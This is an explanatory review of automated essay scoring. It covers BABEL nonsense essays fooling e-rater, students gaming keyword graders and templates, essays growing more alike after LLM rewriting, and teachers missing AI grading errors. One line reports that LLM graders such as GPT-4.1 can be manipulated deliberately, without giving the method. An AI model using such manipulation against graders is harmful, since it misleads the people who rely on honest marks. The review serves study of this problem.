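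Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in four weekly meetings in 2014, designing it around the proxies that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). The user enters up to three keywords, and the program produces paragraphs of long, rare words in roughly grammatical sentences. For example, the keywords "snow" and "holidays" produced "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

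Perelman submitted these essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. The 19 essays that took a position on an issue averaged 5.4 out of 6, and the 19 that analysed an argument averaged 5.3. Grouping his published results by length shows how much length contributed:

| Length | Essays | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4.2 |
| 600 to 900 words | 7 | 5.1 |
| Over 900 words | 26 | 5.6 |

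Perelman made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. The extra paragraphs had no more meaning than the first ones, but the longest essays scored 1.4 points higher than the shortest. The only essay over 1,000 words got no score because it exceeded the site's limit.

The site's comments were wrong too. They said that a top-scoring essay "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". This was probably a standard description of the mark, so it could only be as accurate as the mark.

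#### Why the proxies failed

E-rater's score, like Page's, is a weighted sum of proxies. BABEL supplied long, rare words without the skills that usually come with them. Perelman compares scoring by proxies to judging how well read people are by the books in their homes, even though an interior decorator can buy books by the foot.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) compared BABEL essays with student essays that had received similar marks from e-rater. The two groups did not overlap on the feature that measures how sophisticated the vocabulary is. E-rater's measurements therefore contained strong evidence that no student had written the BABEL essays. But e-rater calculates the mark as a weighted sum, which cannot treat an extreme value as suspicious, so the strange vocabulary still counted towards the mark.

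Human raters seem to combine qualities differently. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that GRE raters appeared to follow conditional rules. Suppose an essay deserves a 6 for language and a 1 for ideas. A formula that weights the two equally gives it 3.5, but a rater following a conditional rule might give no more than a 2 to any essay without relevant ideas, however good its language. Under the formula, a writer with no relevant ideas can still raise the score by improving the language.

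### Does catching the nonsense fix the scorer?

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays to develop a way of detecting them. The essays were for 100 questions from five high-stakes writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. They then trained a second program to tell BABEL essays from real ones, using the features e-rater already calculated. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly.

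Vocabulary alone would have separated nearly all the essays, which makes that perfect result less impressive. The harder requirement was to avoid flagging honest writers. Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests, and by their breakdown it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had judged 58 of the 90 essays unscorable, given 31 the lowest mark and given one a 2. The detector therefore did honest writers almost no harm, especially since a flag in a high-stakes test only sends the essay to another person.

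Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist". No student can run BABEL in an exam room, and he had built it to show that the formula measured the wrong things. The detector does not change the formula. A student who memorises impressive words and pads every paragraph will probably not be flagged, and may still score higher than the essay deserves.

The ETS data partly support him. Cahill and colleagues also tried a 2016 version of e-rater with new features, including one for coherence. It gave many BABEL essays lower marks than before, but still much higher than they deserved. On a task where students compare two sources, the marks did not change, and nearly every essay still got a 5.

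But Perelman's claim about students needs its own evidence, since a trick that works when used heavily may fail when used sparingly. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays got the same mark as before. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how much a student could gain by using as many words and phrases as a person can realistically memorise.

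Cahill and colleagues accept that BABEL essays are easy to detect and that essays with only some nonsense will be harder. As a more general approach, they measured how closely an essay's words were related in meaning, averaged over every pair. This separated BABEL essays from real ones well on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the task with two sources. The measure would also be another proxy, because an essay on school lunches could use only closely related words about food and still make no argument.

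The effect of fooling an automated scorer also depends on how its mark is used. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) describe e-rater being used only to check the human mark on GRE essays. If the two marks were within half a point, the human mark stood; otherwise, a second person marked the essay and the two human marks were averaged. Under this arrangement, a student could fool e-rater completely and gain almost nothing. By 2020, however, ETS was averaging the human mark with e-rater's when the two closely agreed, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes. If a one-point gap counts as close agreement, an essay that gets a 3 from the human and an inflated 4 from e-rater ends up with 3.5.

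### Do ordinary students game scorers?

The clearest classroom case comes from 2020, when Lazare Simmons, aged 12, got 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer history homework on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. According to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020), his mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, looked at the correct answers that the platform revealed afterwards and guessed that it was searching for keywords.

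Lazare began answering with two sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant. For a question about the location of Constantinople, the list included "caravan", "ship" and "India". The Independent reported that his mother wrote that he now got 100% on every assignment and had gone "from an F to an A+ without learning a thing". He told The Verge that gaming the grader seemed "an easy way to get a good grade" (article reposted by Low, 2020). The company did not respond to The Verge, but it stated on its help pages that answers to certain questions got 0% if they contained no keywords.

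Other students got full marks by copying the question into the answer box. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that more than 20,000 American schools used the platform, though short answers were only a small part of the work.

These are anecdotes about short answers, and searching for keywords is much cruder than e-rater's method. Still, they undermine the argument that only experts can fool a scorer. An adult had to work out the rule, but a 12-year-old could use it straight away. A pupil whose parents had no time to study the platform would have kept the score of 50. NCTE worries that gaming separates students by whether they know the tricks rather than by how well they write.

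#### Memorised text in high-stakes tests

Large tests provide evidence from many more people. On the GRE, as on the English test described earlier, e-rater gave essays from China higher marks than human raters did, and memorised text is again a suspected cause. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues found a gap of up to 0.60 standard deviations on the issue task.

ETS later asked its raters about these essays. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a blog post by a test-preparation teacher, quotes the resulting 2018 report. The raters often saw "shell text", meaning memorised sentences general enough to fit almost any topic. They had been trained to treat it neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater had not been trained to do this and, according to the report, "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell text.

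The word "may" is appropriate because a difference between groups can have several causes. A direct test would be to remove the shell text from a sample of essays and measure how far each marker's score fell. The raters said that some test takers used shell text to structure their essays better without losing originality, much as many people learn to write in a new language, so memorising phrases isn't always gaming.

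Pearson, which runs a competing test, has gone further in trying to detect memorised text. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) studies answers to the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect where people study, work and live. Websites and influencers offer test takers "templates", which are complete essays with gaps for words from the question. One begins with a "colossal upsurge" in the number of people who believe something, and the test taker fills in the belief.

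Samant and colleagues' detector compares each answer with a list of known templates and with the question itself. It then estimates how much of the text the test taker wrote independently, and a classifier uses these figures to decide whether to flag the answer. The researchers tested it on 106 answers that experts had labelled.

| Experts' label | Answers | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
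| Significant use of templates | 55 | 32 (58%) |
| Little or no use, or some use | 51 | 0 |

The researchers set the detector to be cautious, because a false accusation could do serious harm. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 51 answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. The experts' labels are also uncertain. In a separate exercise, two readers agreed only 77% of the time on whether an answer used a template. Readers often gave a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same words in several answers. A person who marks a single essay can therefore be fooled by a template too.

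Each time Pearson released a new version of the detector, it caught more answers at first and then fewer over the following months. Samant and colleagues looked at recent answers and social media and found that test takers had moved to new templates. Forum users warned that the "algorithm had changed". Models can also adapt to a fixed scorer when trained against it, but here thousands of people adapted by sharing advice.

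Pearson withheld the detection rates and dates, so outsiders can't tell how common templates are or how quickly each detector becomes less effective. Samant and colleagues also don't report how many marks test takers gain by using a template. They had the impression that online videos increasingly tell test takers that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they must address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid errors. If they're right, the detectors have made gaming the test more like learning to write English, even though they miss many templates.

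### What language models change

A language model has no published list of scoring weights for a coaching school to study, and word lists or BABEL-style nonsense would probably not raise scores much with a current model. Polished prose is more likely to raise them. Corsi and colleagues found that models' marks depended more on measurable features of language than staff marks did, and students can now get polished language from an AI system in seconds.

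ETS has compared human and automated marks on essays that AI wrote for GRE questions. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that these essays did better than human-written ones on language features, even when their ideas were fairly limited. E-rater gave them higher marks than trained human raters did. Hao, a director of research at ETS, argues that this doesn't mean e-rater is flawed, since its developers trained it on essays by people, whose command of language usually goes with the quality of their reasoning. But BABEL exposed the same weakness. Language is a reliable proxy for reasoning only while writers are honest and unaided, so relying on it is a flaw in a scorer once they can get help, whatever the reason for choosing it.

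E-rater is not a language model, and a language model might be better at noticing thin ideas. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on essays it had written itself. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's national grade 12 exam, using the question, two source texts and the marking criteria rewritten as advice. It then marked them in nine categories, each worth up to three points, with a prompt that told it not to be lenient. It gave 19 of the 20 essays the maximum of 27 points and took one point off the other for spelling.

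| Essays | Marked by | Average out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 764 by students | Two human graders | 13.95 |
| The same 764 | GPT-4.1 | 18.2 |
| 20 by GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 26.95 |
| 20 by GPT-4.1 | Human graders | Not tested |

The 13-point gap between the averages of 26.95 and 13.95 reflects differences in both the writer and the marker. GPT-4.1 gave the students' essays about 4 points more than the human graders did, so roughly a third of the gap comes from more generous marking. When GPT-4.1 marks both sets of essays, the gap is just under 9 points.

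The AI essays may well have deserved much of that. GPT-4.1 was given the criteria and wasn't affected by exam nerves, and its essays were compared with those from a trial exam in which some students wrote only a few words. But the model may also have overrated fluent prose or favoured text that resembled its own. If the essays are as good as their marks, a student who hands one in is cheating, but the scorer has judged the work correctly. If they aren't, anyone with access to the model can get undeserved marks.

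Karjus and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison of machines and students. They take it to show that current criteria describe qualities a language model can reliably produce. That goes a little too far, because the same model was the only judge of whether it had produced them. Human graders awarded full marks only nine times in more than 1,500 gradings of student essays, and never twice to the same essay, so they might have found something to criticise in the 19 essays the model scored as perfect.

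Asking two people to mark the 20 essays, mixed in with student work, would take only 40 gradings. If GPT-4.1 overrated its own essays by as much as the students', the human average should be about 23. A much lower average would mean that it overrated its own essays by more than the students'. The graders could also mark essays by a different model to test whether GPT-4.1 favours its own writing or fluent prose in general. The maximum score of 27 complicates the calculation because it limited how far GPT-4.1 could overrate an essay.

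Language-model graders are also open to deliberate manipulation, as Karjus and colleagues confirmed in a small test of GPT-4.1.

None of these studies observed students trying to win marks from a language model. In a supervised exam, students can't ask a model to write the essay, but they can ask it for a template beforehand. Pearson's detector checks whether an essay's sentences match its list of known templates, and Pearson's human readers relied on having seen the templates before. If a model wrote a new template for one student, it wouldn't be on the list and no reader would have seen it.

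## Does automated feedback make essays more alike?

Essays become more alike when a language model rewrites them or supplies much of their text. There is no good evidence that this happens when students only read a model's comments and do the rewriting themselves, but few researchers have looked. Most studies tested rewriting or suggested text, so they are weak evidence about feedback.

### Three kinds of convergence

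When a class revises its essays with the same software, the essays might gain more of the features that the scorer rewards, such as clear links between paragraphs. They might also become more alike or pick up the software's phrasing. These changes often happen together, but one can happen without the others. For example, if the scorer rewards evidence and each student adds different evidence, every essay gains a feature the scorer rewards, while the essays as a group become more varied.

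To test whether revision moves essays towards what a scorer rewards, researchers measure a feature before and after revision and compare the averages and the spread. To test whether it moves them towards the model's phrasing, they need either some of the model's own text or a detector that estimates how much of an essay a model wrote. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) took AI drafts that people had edited to suit their own style and compared them with the model's text and with writing done without AI. The edited drafts were still closer in style to the model's text.

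To measure movement towards each other, software turns each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of essays and take the average:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of numbers for two essays, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a.

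Suppose three students write essays arguing that school should start later. We can count each essay's sentences about sleep, road safety and exam results, and use those three counts in place of an embedding.

| Essay | Before revision (sleep, safety, results) | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 2 |
| B | 0, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 4 |
| C | 4, 0, 3 | 4, 2, 4 |

Before revision, the similarity of A and B is (3×0 + 4×4 + 0×3) / (5 × 5) = 0.64. The other two pairs have similarities of 0.48 and 0.36, so the average is 0.49. After revision, every pair has a similarity of 32/36, so the average is 0.89.

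The essays are now much more alike, although no student copied a sentence from a classmate or a model. Each student mainly added the argument their essay was missing. A rise in average similarity therefore doesn't show what caused it or whether it is bad.

### When a model rewrites every essay

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American Electoral College, the same number written by GPT-5-mini from the instructions alone, and GPT-5-mini's rewrites of the student essays. The model rewrote each student's essay three times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt asked it to "please improve" the essay, another asked for a stronger argument structure, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way.

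GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays on five aspects of structure and on overall quality. For each aspect, Inoshita and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between essays disappeared:

share of variance lost = 1 − (variance after rewriting / variance before)

With the "please improve" prompt, the standard deviation for cohesion fell from 0.47 to 0.22, a 78% loss of variance (1 − 0.22²/0.47²). A negative figure means the essays differed more after rewriting.

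| Aspect | "Please improve" | Specific structural changes | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 78% | 68% | 69% |
| Originality of structure | 36% | 29% | 52% |
| Depth of argument | 47% | −89% | 52% |
| Range of viewpoints | −30% | −4% | −46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | −36% | −41% | −31% |

The weakest third of the student essays averaged 2.09 out of 5 on cohesion, and the strongest third averaged 3.49. After being rewritten with the "please improve" prompt, they averaged 4.07 and 4.12. Rewriting helped the weak essays most, but the 34 essays with the most original structures fell from 2.86 to 2.05 on originality.

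The rewritten essays also resembled the model's own. Inoshita and colleagues measured this with a ratio that would be 0 if the average rewritten essay matched the average student essay and 1 if it matched the average AI essay. It was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the prompt. The rewritten essays did not lie on a straight line between the students' essays and the model's, which the researchers took as a sign that the combination had produced something new. A simpler explanation fits at least one of the prompts, which asked for counterarguments. The essays rewritten with that prompt therefore covered more viewpoints than either the students' essays or the model's.

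Inoshita and colleagues consider the result for depth of argument their most novel finding, because the same model made essays more alike with two prompts and more varied with the third. They conclude that convergence depends on how people use AI and is not inherent in it. The depth scores are poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. Suppose GPT-5 gives only whole marks, as the scale suggests. If 4% of essays get a 4 and the rest get a 3, the average is 3.04 and the standard deviation is 0.20, exactly the published figures for "please improve". If 36% get a 4, the average is 3.36 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The published figures for the specific prompt are 3.36 and 0.37, and averaging three readings of each essay would account for the lower standard deviation. The "diversification" could therefore mean only that the average fell between two marks instead of close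 to one.

Cohesion scores have the same problem, since GPT-5 may give a 4 to almost any fluent essay, so very different essays could get the same score. Essay length doesn't depend on GPT-5's judgement. Its standard deviation fell from 918 characters to between 588 and 720, so the essays did become more uniform, at least in length.

No students took part in the rewriting, so the experiment shows what would happen if every student pasted an essay into the same model and handed in the output. Students who get comments instead can ignore them, and those who act on them still have to word the changes themselves.

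### Suggestions and cultural style

Autocomplete leaves the writer more control, because each suggestion is only a few words long and the writer can refuse it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested it on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote three short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. In that group, accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

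The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Similarity also rose within each country, but by less. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations, when only 118 people wrote the texts.

Measuring the similarity between Indian and American writing can't show which group changed, so Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had AI suggestions with Americans who had none, and then the reverse. Suggestions moved the Indian writers towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved the Americans towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12). This doesn't show whether the Indian writers moved towards an American style or towards the model's own style, which might already be closer to American writing.

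Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the requests for leave, which mention no national dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

The loss is easier to see in the texts. One Indian writer who had no suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. The second description is accurate, but with a few words changed it could be about Christmas, which was always the first festival the model suggested.

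### AI text without convergence

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no convergence in the essays they studied. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. All the students had an introductory text on their topic. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. Everyone then took a test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

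A detector classified 6.6% of the text in the first essays as AI-generated in the group without AI, and 22.2 percentage points more in the group with AI. Yet the essays in the AI group were no more alike. Their average similarity was 0.003 higher than the other group's 0.788, a difference well within the margin of error.

The way students used AI seems the best explanation for why this experiment didn't find that it made essays more alike. About 30% of those who could use it didn't, and most of the others mainly asked it to explain things. By the published percentages, only about six students had it do the work for them, and about 19 more had it do part of the work. These 25 were spread over six combinations of topic and question, so only about one pair in 20 consisted of two such essays. If those pairs were more alike by 0.1, the group average would rise by just 0.005, too little for this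 experiment to detect. Contractor and Reyes offer a different explanation, that open-ended essay questions leave room for many valid answers. This is not very convincing, because a question about one's favourite food is even more open, and AI suggestions made those answers more alike.

The result can still help a college decide whether to allow AI, because it shows how a real group of students used it. But it doesn't show that AI-written essays are as varied as those written by people.

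A week later, the detector found almost no AI-like text in either group, and the essays in one group were still no more alike than those in the other. The students couldn't copy from a model this time, so the detector result indicates that they hadn't absorbed its phrasing, though they had been exposed to it for only 35 minutes.

The AI group did seem to have learned more. On the first test, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3% (0.28 standard deviations). Some of this gap may be due to cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during the test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. On the test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group's advantage was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.07). Graders also rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations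 higher, with similar uncertainty.

The few students who had AI do the work for them scored much higher than the group without AI on the first essay (by 1.5 standard deviations) and slightly lower on the second. Students chose how to use AI, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that students who no longer have the tool lose the phrasing they borrowed from it but can remember what it explained.

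### How much of this evidence concerns feedback alone?

Very little of it does, because the AI could supply text in all three of the experiments above.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of advice from the effect of model-written text. It uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, which the students had revised after human experts commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three language models the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions had changed the meaning slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions changed it more, mostly in one direction, and often did so even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. Since the students and the models worked from the same comments, the convergence must have come from the models' rewriting.

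In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. The 28 who generated little or none of their text with it, and used it mainly for information or advice, wrote essays about as varied as those of people without access. Heavy users' essays were more alike. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with more to say may have relied on it less.

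Experiments with fiction also suggest that variety depends more on who writes than on who comments. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a chain of AI systems to plan, write, review and revise stories, and put people in one of these roles at a time. People made the stories much more varied when they planned or revised them, but had much less effect when they only reviewed them and left the revision to AI.

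However, the experts who commented on the 86 essays were human. AI comments could push students in a common direction if the comments are alike, and *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are. It compared 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers with comments by six models on the same assignments. The average similarity between comments was 27% to 50% higher for the models than for the teachers. Of the models' comments, 73% called for mechanical fixes, compared with 48% of the teachers'. The models' comments also prompted students less often to connect ideas or judge their own writing. Asking the models for more varied comments mostly changed the wording.

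Similar comments don't necessarily produce similar essays, since "Add an example here" can lead 30 students to 30 different examples. But the models' comments also contained longer passages of ready-made text than the teachers' did, and a student who pastes in a suggested sentence brings their essay closer to the model's phrasing, even without asking for a rewrite.

The randomised trial *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* provides some evidence about students who received only feedback. When the model in Inoshita and colleagues' experiment rewrote essays, the gap in cohesion between the weakest and strongest thirds almost vanished. In this trial, AI feedback raised scores, but students with better first drafts kept about as much of their lead with it as without it. The spread of final scores also didn't differ significantly between the groups, after allowing for first drafts.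 These results only measure convergence towards what the scorer rewards, because essays can receive the same score and be very different, or share many phrases and receive different scores.

Researchers will also find it hard to separate feedback from rewriting in ordinary courses. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) describes a course in which 81% of students used ChatGPT for feedback. A detector classified 28% of the essays as probably AI-generated and another 12% as mixed. If essays from such a course became more alike, nobody could tell whether the feedback was responsible.

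The FeedbackWriter trial in Michigan avoids much of this difficulty because it gave students only comments that a teaching assistant had approved. Lu and colleagues could compare how similar the revised essays are without recruiting new students or doing extra marking.

### When is convergence a fault?

If every student in the Michigan course learns that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax, their essays will become more alike, and that is a good result. It is also good if essays become more alike because students spell correctly, and usually if they do so because students link their paragraphs clearly. Inoshita and colleagues make this point about cohesion.

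Convergence is a problem when the assignment has many good answers and the software leads students to one of them. In the experiment on money and happiness, essays that took no side were 69% more common among heavy users of the model than among people without it. So many people are unlikely to have reached a neutral answer independently, even though it can be a good one. The Diwali example involves a similar loss, because only the writer could have supplied the missing details. Convergence can also be a problem when the scorer rewards a proxy for quality, such as length, because essays that all get longer become more alike without getting better.

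A teacher who sees only the finished essays may not be able to tell learning from imitation. Setting a second essay without the software, as Contractor and Reyes did, also helps, though students can memorise stock phrases or pick up a model's habits and use them there.

Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that students relied on automated feedback. Thirty students may all write that Jo Ann Robinson distributed the flyers for the Montgomery bus boycott because they all read the source carefully. If they all credit Rosa Parks after using the same software, they probably trusted a comment they should have checked.

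## Do human checkers catch the AI marker's mistakes?

Human checkers only partly correct the AI marker's mistakes. In the largest experiment, teachers reviewed a mark out of ten that was three points too low or too high, and their own marks were still wrong by one and a half to two points on average. Most of that error occurred whether they thought the mark came from an AI or a colleague. Marking the work before seeing the AI's mark seems to help, but it takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

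Many plans for AI marking depend on a person checking the AI's marks. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a test on handwritten university exams, found that the AI's marks differed from a human's by about two-thirds of a mark on average. A difference of that size could change the grade of a student near a boundary, and the main protection the paper offers these students is that a person reviews every grade.

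### The Greek experiment

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) use grading to test how well experts oversee AI. They recruited 1,339 teachers in Greek schools for an online survey. Each teacher saw a student exercise in their own subject, with a list that labelled each of its five answers correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

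The 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

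| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, fair mark 8 (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, fair mark 2 (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

News reports say that the AI label made the gap 22% larger for harsh marks. That figure is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the gap under the colleague label. The adjustment accounts for teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, and for how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. Without it, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Either way, the label lowered the student's mark by less than a third of a point.

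Goulas and colleagues describe the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh mark from an AI. The averages are consistent with that description. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given an 8, 46% would have kept the 5 under the colleague label and 53% under the AI label. But the same averages could also arise if almost every teacher raised the mark about halfway to 8.

For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Showing that the direction of the error matters therefore requires comparing the two effects directly. Goulas and colleagues report that the difference is significant in a model that combines all the teachers, but the separate estimates are less convincing. They differ by 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if they are independent, so the difference would not be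 significant. The public registration, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, lists a comparison of the two labels but not one of harsh and lenient errors. The finding that direction matters needs to be repeated in another study.

### Anchoring and deference

Two effects can keep a wrong mark in place. Anchoring is the influence of any suggested mark, whoever suggested it. Deference, in this setting, is the extra influence a mark has because it comes from an AI. The Greek experiment measures deference well, because only the label differed between the groups. The label accounts for 0.2 to 0.3 points of the 1.58-point gap that remained when teachers reviewed a harsh "AI" mark, so most of the gap would remain if a colleague had suggested the same mark.

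Anchoring doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, though, and the experiment can't show how much it does explain, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers would give a weak answer more than 2 even without a suggested mark, to reward effort or avoid a humiliating mark. Others may have thought the five answers deserved different weights. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers "anchor strongly", and cite clusters of marks "at the benchmark grade". But elsewhere in the paper, the benchmark is the fair mark, and a cluster there would be evidence that teachers corrected the error. They may have meant the suggested mark.

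To explain the deference, the researchers propose that strictness looks like competence. As Megalokonomou puts it in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, people read a strict AI as competent but don't give a lenient one the same benefit of the doubt. The evidence comes from questions that teachers answered after marking, about the first grader's ability, fairness, intent and responsibility, and whether its reasoning made sense. For each rating, the researchers estimated how much of the label's effect passed through it:

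indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on the rating) × (effect of the rating on the gap)

For harsh marks, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.22, or 73% of the total effect of 0.30. The indirect effect through responsibility was 47% of the total. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed them separately.

This explanation is less certain than the main result. A teacher who had just left a 5 in place might have rated the grader as capable to justify that decision. The paper's accounts of the ratings are also inconsistent. In one passage, teachers rate the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. If teachers leave larger errors uncorrected when they think the grader is capable, those ratings should make the indirect effect for harsh marks negative. In another passage, the AI label is associated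 with higher perceived ability, which would make the effect positive. The data are public, so other researchers could resolve the contradiction.

The teachers' general distrust of AI did not stop them from accepting its harsh grading mistakes. When asked how willing they were to let AI grade, on a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this mismatch between opinion and behaviour was the most surprising finding. The deference was significant only among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, which led to headlines about experts with a blind spot. But the paper advises caution about differences between these groups, because some of the intervals overlap.

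Experts don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better on average when they saw them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test of checkers has to count the correct outputs they leave alone as well as the errors they catch. A teacher who overruled every AI mark would catch every mistake but get no benefit from the AI. Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so we can't use its results to distinguish teachers who recognise errors from those who tend to change marks regardless.

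The task was also much easier than reviewing an essay mark, because the list of correct and incorrect answers made the fair mark almost obvious. Without such a list, teachers reviewing essay marks might rely more on the suggested mark, or they might read more closely than they did in a seven-minute survey that affected no real students.

### Does an explanation help?

Two more trials on teachers and AI grading could answer some of these questions, but their results don't appear to have been published yet. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several pieces of work with no AI mark, with an AI mark, or with an AI mark plus a one-sentence reason and some context about the task. Some of the AI marks would be wrong. The group without an AI mark would finally make it possible to measure anchoring.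 But teachers would get the reason and the context together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial with 3,000 teachers, due to finish in July 2026. A third would mark without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers would also vary the student's name to see whether AI reduces or increases bias in marking.

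Until those results arrive, the best evidence on explanations comes from other tasks, and it is discouraging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly found that, in judgements about tutoring, written reasons made people more willing to accept the AI's correct suggestions and less likely to reject its wrong ones. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right about 80% of the time.

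Giving teachers a one-sentence reason for the AI's mark would probably make them more likely to accept a wrong mark, unless the reason is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. If the AI gives an essay a 3 because "it never mentions an opposing view", a teacher can look for one, but if the reason is "the analysis lacks depth", the teacher would have to judge the whole essay again to check it.

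Longer explanations also give human checkers more to read. Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026), in *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, showed seven teaching assistants at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, a prototype that explains its mark on every criterion and displays its past agreement with human markers. Four worried about the workload, and one said the prototype wouldn't save time because there was so much more to read. Another said of the marks for language and referencing style, "You can almost blindly accept it." The prototype's figures showed lower agreement with human markers on language than on content. Participants were told this but still preferred to trust it on form.

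### Why agreement after seeing the AI's mark proves little

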